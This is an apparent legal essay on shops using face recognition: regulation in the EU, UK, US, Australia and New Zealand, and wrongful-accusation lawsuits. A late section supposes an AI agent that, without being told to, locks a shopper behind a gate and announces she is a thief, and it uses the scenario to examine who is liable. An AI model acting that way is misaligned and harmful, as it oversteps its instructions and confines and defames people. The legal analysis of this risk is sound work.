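New Zealand's privacy commissioner examined face matching while a supermarket group was still testing it. Foodstuffs North Island tried it in 25 shops for seven months in 2024. Each shop kept its own watchlist, and two trained employees had to agree on a match before anyone approached a customer. Even with this check, staff in Rotorua mistook one woman for a thief. The system sent 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208. An evaluation that used comparison shops estimated that serious harmful behaviour fell by 16%. Sainsbury's reported a much larger fall, of 46%, but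 measured different things. In 2025 the commissioner found that the trial had complied with the law, and issued a code that requires organisations to show that their use of biometrics is necessary and proportionate. As Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC* explains, the code lets an organisation run a limited trial before it has to prove necessity. This makes sense when a technology's benefits are hard to predict, provided that the trial ends if they don't appear.

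### Which rules apply in December 2026?

The EU AI Act's ban on live face recognition covers only law enforcement, but other parts of the Act apply to shops, landlords and employers. The EU has postponed the most important of these parts.

| Rule | Does it reach private owners? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on live biometric identification in public places | No, unless they act for law enforcement | In force, with exceptions |
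| EU bans on emotion recognition at work, on scraping faces to build databases, and on using biometrics to infer traits such as race or religion | Yes | In force, with some exceptions |
| EU duty to make clear that people are dealing with an AI system | Yes, through their suppliers | In force, with some exceptions |
| EU high-risk rules, including those on face matching and the management of workers | Yes | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
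| Illinois biometric privacy law | Yes, with exemptions for some businesses | In force |
| Portland ban on face recognition in places open to the public | Yes, within the city | In force |

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's member states gave final approval to a delay on 29 June, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The delay was meant to allow technical standards and supporting bodies to be ready before enforcement begins, as Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains. This aim is reasonable, since suppliers can't easily prove that they comply with a standard before it is written.

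But the delay leaves people with much less protection. The postponed rules will require suppliers to design systems like the one in Ruth's supermarket so that two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppliers will also have to test accuracy and keep technical records. Until the rules apply, a shopper in Paris or Madrid has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

A less well-known EU rule could affect talking cameras. Suppliers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. VdA, a Portuguese law firm, lists this duty separately from the ones the EU postponed. LVT's "powerful illusion of a live guard" would be risky to sell in Europe. A supplier might argue that a recorded-sounding warning is obviously artificial, but that would be difficult to argue while advertising that it sounds like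 a live guard.

Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get a person's written consent before collecting measurements of their face. People can sue over a violation without proving any further harm. The law has no exception for catching shoplifters, so a shop that wants to scan everyone can't realistically comply, because shoplifters are unlikely to consent. Washington State's law exempts biometric systems that companies use to prevent shoplifting.

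Since January 2021, Portland, Oregon, has banned private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, with a few exceptions such as unlocking one's own phone. The ban does not cover shops in the suburbs. A city can pass such a rule quickly, and it is easy to understand, but it also forbids a narrow system that looks only for people who have attacked staff. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely such a list is to stay limited to violent offenders, and Facewatch's list was also supposed to focus on serious cases.

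### Why did the outcomes differ?

Each regulator had to prove something different. The FTC can act against a business practice that is likely to cause substantial harm, if customers can't reasonably avoid the harm and the benefits don't outweigh it. False accusations were therefore central to its case against Rite Aid. Secrecy strengthened the case, because customers could not avoid cameras they didn't know about. Australian law applies as soon as a camera collects a face, so Bunnings needed a justification even for scanning customers its software did not flag. Once the tribunal had accepted a justification, errors mattered much less.

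Britain and Spain reached different results even though their data protection laws had the same origin, so the legal test does not explain the difference. In 2021 Spain's regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.5 million for live face matching. Mercadona's system looked for people whom courts had ordered to stay away from its shops, a much stricter condition than a shop worker's reasonable suspicion. The regulator still found the scanning unnecessary and disproportionate. The ICO also found that Facewatch had broken the law, but gave it time to improve.

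The evidence of harm was much stronger against Rite Aid than against Facewatch. The FTC had counts of alerts that could not have been correct, and many accounts of what employees did in response to alerts. The ICO relied heavily on documents that Facewatch supplied, and it closed the case before the best-known British mistakes happened. This helps explain the ICO's decision in 2023, but it explains the years since less well, because people have kept coming forward.

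A shortage of staff is part of the explanation. Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point* describes record pressure from complaints and a "serious capacity issue". Investigating one shopper's removal takes staff away from other work, and a regulator short of time may prefer companies that cooperate, as the ICO said Facewatch did. But the shortage doesn't determine where the ICO assigns the staff it has. The face recognition section of the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) is about the police. The ICO had audited four forces and was auditing or about to audit two more. The update mentions no equivalent programme for shops, although Facewatch alone was sending them more than a thousand alerts a day.

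The timing of the American and Australian decisions is also discouraging. The systems were already off when the regulators acted, because journalists and a consumer group had exposed them years earlier. Facewatch's system was running throughout the ICO's investigation and has since spread to many more shops.

### Does a sign give shoppers a choice?

The Australian tribunal excused Bunnings from asking customers for consent but still required it to tell them about the cameras. Vladimirova, in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, warns that consent may become symbolic, recognised in law but making no difference in practice. The worry is justified, particularly if schools and workplaces use the same argument. But consent could never have worked well at the door of a hardware shop. Even the commissioner accepted that asking every customer was unreasonable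 or impracticable, and a system that scans only people who agree would miss most of the thieves. A strict consent rule is in effect a ban on this kind of camera, and legislators who want a ban could enact one explicitly, as Portland did.

A sign gives people some choice if they see it in time and can shop elsewhere. The Rite Aid order addresses timing by requiring notices where customers can read them before a camera collects their data. But a notice doesn't give a choice to customers who have nowhere else to shop, and everyone has fewer alternatives as more chains install the cameras. In a 2023 survey cited by the OAIC, only 32% of Australians felt in control of their privacy.

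Signs are still worth having because they let journalists, campaigners and regulators find out where the systems are, which Rite Aid's secrecy prevented for years. A customer who has just been ordered out can also learn from a sign that a camera may have been involved.

Ruth would get more from a notice addressed to her. A shop often has people's faces but not their addresses, so it may be unable to write to them when it puts them on a list. But when it orders them out, it could hand them a slip of paper with the date of the alleged offence, the name of the shop that reported it and an address for disputing it. Ruth could then have started her complaint the same evening.

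## Who can be made to pay for a wrongful accusation?

A complaint might get Ruth an apology, but to get money she would usually have to sue or threaten to. She would have a weak case over what the guard actually did, because he told her to leave and she left, and an English shop needs no reason to withdraw a customer's permission to be there.

She would have had stronger legal claims if the guard had treated her worse. Suppose he stops her by the bread, says in front of the queue that she stole gin in March, takes her to a stockroom and searches her bag. Forty minutes later, a manager compares the two pictures and lets her go.

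### Did the shop have the right to hold her?

False imprisonment means deliberately confining someone without consent or legal authority. The guard's honest mistake about who Ruth is would not in itself be a defence. The shop's best reply may be that she went to the stockroom willingly. If she went only because people were looking, the claim could depend on whether the guard blocked her way, held her arm or said she couldn't leave.

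In the United States, the shop could also rely on the shopkeeper's privilege, a right to detain suspected thieves briefly. In Texas, it protects someone who reasonably believes that a person has stolen or is trying to steal property, and detains that person in a reasonable manner and for a reasonable time to investigate who owns the property. Ruth could object to the manner of her detention, because the guard could have spoken to her quietly, and to its length, because comparing two pictures doesn't take forty minutes.

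It is harder to say whether an alert alone justifies holding her. That depends partly on how often the alerts are right, which the guard probably doesn't know. Depending on the software's false-match rate, most alerts could be wrong or only a few, and the message on his phone would look the same.

Even a correct match would show only that Ruth stole gin in March. The privilege exists mainly to let a shop find out whether someone is leaving with its goods. Ruth hasn't picked up her bread yet and the gin is long gone, so the guard has no property to investigate. The shop would be in a much stronger position if staff had watched her because of the alert and seen her put a bottle in her bag.

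A recent ruling about the police supports this view. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud, allegedly relying on a face match alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit in November 2026, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Osorio still has to prove his account, and the detective denies wrongdoing. A police policy text published by the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) similarly states that a face match does not by itself establish probable cause for an arrest. Some states also require shops to have probable cause, but others require only a reasonable belief, so these police standards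 are persuasive but not decisive for shops.

English shops have no such privilege. A guard has only a citizen's power of arrest, and once a theft is over, he can use it only if someone actually committed the theft. Somebody did steal the gin, so arresting Ruth might be lawful if the guard's suspicion was reasonable and he couldn't leave the arrest to the police. Danielle Horan had paid for her toilet rolls, so no guard could lawfully have arrested her for stealing them, however convincing the alert. On this point, English law protects someone wrongly listed, like Horan, more than someone wrongly matched, like Ruth.

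### Ruth's other claims

Ruth could sue for defamation because the guard called her a thief in front of other people. A claimant in England has to show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation. Five strangers in a bread queue may soon forget the accusation, so her claim would be much stronger if one of them was her employer. The law also protects some mistaken statements made in good faith to someone with a proper interest in hearing them. This protection would probably cover the alert to the guard's phone, but not what he said to the queue.

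To claim for negligence, Ruth would have to show that the shop owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her damage. An untested system and an untrained guard would be good evidence of carelessness. Damage would be harder to show, because English courts don't usually compensate people for distress in negligence unless they suffered a physical injury or a recognised psychiatric illness. Many American states have similar limits. Ruth could claim if the episode left her with an anxiety disorder, but probably not if she was miserable for a week.

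In Britain, Ruth could bring a discrimination claim, arguing that the system puts people of her race at a particular disadvantage that the shop can't justify. She wouldn't have to show that anyone intended this, but she would need error rates for different groups, and the supplier holds that data. Shoppers in the United States often rely on an 1866 law that guarantees an equal right to make contracts. It requires deliberate discrimination, so the law probably wouldn't cover a program that nobody intended to be biased.

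European and British data protection law may suit her best, because it allows compensation for distress. If a shop and a supplier are both responsible for the same unlawful use of her data, she can recover the full amount from either and leave them to divide it between themselves. She would not have to establish which of them made the mistake. But she would have to show that they broke the law, and a company that took proper care over accuracy might have complied and still wrongly accused her.

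### When a private match leads to jail

In January 2022, two armed robbers took cash and merchandise from a Sunglass Hut in the Houston area. The chain's parent company, EssilorLuxottica, and Macy's told the police that they had used face matching to identify Harvey Murphy, 61, as a suspect, El-Yaouti (2024) reports in *Macy's Hit With $10M Lawsuit After Faulty AI Facial Recognition Software*. Murphy spent ten days in jail. The prosecutor and Murphy's lawyer confirmed his alibi, and the charges were dropped. Murphy says three men beat and raped him in a jail bathroom before his release, according to PetaPixel's *Grandfather Sues Sunglass Hut After Facial Recognition Led to False Arrest* (2024).

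Murphy sued both companies and three individuals in a Texas court for $10 million. His claims include false imprisonment and negligence, according to Bend Bulletin's *Macy’s faces lawsuit for alleged false arrest due to facial recognition tech* (2024). A company statement reported by Retail Customer Experience described face matching as one of several security methods used in a small number of Macy's stores. Murphy's alibi is confirmed, but the allegations that the software was faulty and the companies were careless have not been proven. No ruling or settlement appears to have become public by December 2026.

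Murphy faces a difficulty that Ruth doesn't, because the police arrested him and the companies only supplied a name. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Rodriguez* (2002), the Texas Supreme Court held that someone who reports a suspect is liable for the arrest that follows only if they directed it or knowingly gave false information. A company that trusts bad software doesn't know that the information is false, so carelessness alone might not be enough for a claim of false imprisonment.

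Jason Killinger was leaving the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, in September 2023 when guards stopped him. The casino's software had matched him with a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the property. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that when a police officer, Richard Jager, arrived, Killinger had several identity documents with him, including a driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. Jager rang his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could establish who he was. Jager said he suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the state's motor vehicle department.

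Killinger sued the casino, which settled. The casino has not disclosed the terms, according to IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*. The settlement probably helped Killinger, but it leaves no public finding on whether the casino was careless.

Killinger's case against Jager continued. According to Killinger's amended complaint, Jager testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened and that he had nothing to corroborate the match. In March the judge allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant. Killinger alleges that poorly trained officers have made thousands of unlawful arrests based on face matches, but no court has found this to be true.

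The dispute with the city depends on training, according to the headline of Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026). An American city does not automatically pay for its officers' mistakes. Someone who blames poor training usually has to show that earlier violations had alerted the city to the problem. Killinger has therefore asked for the names of 168 people whom Reno police cited or took away after matches at the Peppermill. Conneller's *Wrongly Arrested Peppermill Casino Guest Seeks Names of 168 Others Flagged* (2026) reports that the city objects on privacy grounds and says only 16 of the incidents came before Killinger's arrest. Nothing yet shows how many of the 168 matches were wrong. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Innocence Project began supporting Killinger in September, according to Burt's *Civil liberties groups join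 lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (2026).

### If an AI agent acts alone

Now suppose the supermarket has no guard. An AI agent receives the alert, locks the exit gate with Ruth inside, and announces over a loudspeaker that she is a thief. She can't sue the agent, because the law treats it as property. She would have to choose among several ways to hold the companies behind it liable.

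| Route | Usual target | What Ruth would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's act is the owner's own | Owner | The owner meant the gate to confine people whom the system flagged |
| Employer-style liability | Owner | The AI agent counts as a worker who wronged her on the job |
| Negligent selection or supervision | Owner | The owner chose or watched over the system carelessly, which harmed her |
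| Product liability | Supplier or developer | A defect in the system harmed her |

The first route works well if head office set the gate to lock at every alert, because head office then intended to confine whoever triggered one, as much as a manager who locked the gate by hand would. But if head office only told the agent to reduce losses, and the agent locked the gate without being told to, no person may have intended to confine anyone.

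Employers must pay for wrongs that human guards commit in the course of their work, even if the employers did nothing wrong themselves. But courts normally base this liability on a wrong by the employee, and a program can't legally commit one. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has the same gap. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the American rules, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

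That could still help Ruth, since it leads back to the argument that the machine's act is the owner's. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim from a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. But the passenger only had to show that the airline had been careless about its information, whereas false imprisonment requires an intention to confine.

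Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, argue that an owner could be liable for choosing an AI agent without reasonable checks, or for failing to supervise it. If the agent selects other agents to do some of its work, they think failure to supervise is the more likely basis for a claim. Either way, Ruth would have to know what the owner checked, and she would still face the damage problem in negligence.

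Under strict product liability, someone harmed by a defective product can claim against any company in the supply chain, however careful it was. Gabison and Xian point out that software has features of both a product and a service, and that harm from a service usually leads to an inquiry into negligence. A new EU directive settles part of this question by treating software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not humiliation or lost time, so it would help in a case like Murphy's far more than in one like Ruth's.

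A claim against the developer of a general-purpose model would be harder still, because the developer can say that it supplied a model for many uses and that the supermarket connected it to a gate. Gabison and Xian note that users may be unable to find or fix a model's defects, which is a reason to make the provider pay, but that providers can't foresee everything users will do with it. They recommend that the companies divide the risk by contract once the law is clear. Such a contract can determine who finally bears the cost, but Ruth never signed it, so it shouldn't determine whether she can sue.

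### Where scholars disagree

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt argues that agency law describes the problem better than it solves it. The law has long dealt with agents who know more than their employers and can use their own judgement. But its remedies rely on incentives and monitoring, and a program has no wages to lose and may make decisions too quickly for anyone to monitor. Kolt wants new technical and legal arrangements that make agents' activities visible and take account of people other than the user.

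Deven Desai and Mark Riedl are more optimistic. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), they argue that an AI agent may be easier to control than a person because it acts by sending requests to other software, which can refuse them. A bank's computer, for example, could reject a suspicious payment. The argument is convincing when someone with different interests runs the other software. In the supermarket, the chain owns both the agent and the gate. It could make the gate stay open until a person confirms the match, but neither Ruth nor anyone acting for her can require it to.

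Desai and Riedl also hold that humans must remain responsible for what agents do. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, look for a way courts could trace that responsibility. They worry that an agent's independence will let everyone escape it, because users can say they gave only a general instruction and developers can say they built only a general tool. They propose that courts treat the goal an agent pursued as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as a stand-in for foresight, and its safeguards as a stand-in for care. The court would then map how each person and company contributed.

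Suppose the logs show that the match was barely above the threshold, the system predicted a high chance of error, and head office had turned off a confirmation step. Mukherjee and Chang's method would assign responsibility to head office. But applying it would require logs, experts and a good deal of court time, which seems disproportionate when the woman spent forty minutes behind a gate.

In cases like Ruth's, it seems simpler and better for the owner to pay for the harm its system does to visitors, and then recover the money from the supplier if the supplier was at fault. Unlike Ruth, a small shop that can't inspect an AI model can still buy insurance or insist that its supplier promise to reimburse it.

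### Why most claims never reach court

In 1997 the English Court of Appeal suggested about £500 (roughly £1,000 in today's money) for the first hour of wrongful detention by the police. If a court awarded Ruth £1,000, a lawyer charging £200 an hour would use it up in five hours. In English small claims, the loser usually doesn't pay the winner's legal fees. American lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, but a third of a small award won't attract many. Murphy could find lawyers because he suffered terrible harm, but someone in Ruth's position might sensibly accept a £150 voucher.

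Secrecy makes a small claim riskier. Ruth would need the pictures, the score and the guard's response, but Facewatch deletes alerts within days. In Killinger's case, the public doesn't know who supplied the casino's software, according to Biometric Update. Someone with a similar claim might struggle to name the right company, and could not find out what the casino settled for.

Contract terms matter most to people with accounts. Many American companies require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually, and the U.S. Supreme Court has generally upheld such terms. Ruth didn't agree to any terms by walking in, but she might have if she had signed up for a loyalty app. In 2024 Disney argued that a man whose wife had died after eating at a restaurant in its Florida resort could not sue, partly because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. It dropped the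 argument after a public outcry.

### What group actions and fixed damages change

Illinois's biometric privacy law deals with small losses by setting minimum damages. A company that breaks the law carelessly owes each person at least $1,000, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. If a chain unlawfully scanned 100,000 shoppers, damages at the lower rate would total $100 million, enough to attract lawyers and concern the company's directors. Since 2024, a person can recover only once if a company scans them repeatedly in the same way.

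In June 2026 a federal judge allowed three groups of iPhone users to sue Apple together under this law over face scans in its Photos app, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026). By October the judge had largely rejected Apple's attempt to avoid a trial, though Apple has not lost the case, as Holland (2026) reports in *Apple can’t escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans*. Shops face similar claims. *Class Action Claims Macy’s Used Clearview AI Database* describes a 2020 lawsuit alleging that Macy's had used Clearview's face database to identify shoppers on its security cameras.

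These cases pay people for having their faces scanned, not for being falsely accused. Ruth would get the same $1,000 as a customer who was scanned but not flagged. False accusations are also harder to combine in one lawsuit because shoppers' experiences differ, from a minute with a quiet guard to an hour in a stockroom. The obstacle is greater in England, where the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) because each person's damage needed individual proof.

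A legislature could instead fix a sum for each wrongful accusation, as European law does for long flight delays. Ruth would have to show only that the shop acted against her because of an alert, and that she was the wrong person or had not done what she was listed for. At £500 each, one mistake a year would cost a shop little, but ten a day would cost a chain about £1.8 million a year. Shops might respond by disputing more cases or keeping fewer records, so the law would have to require them to keep a record of each alert long enough for her to claim.
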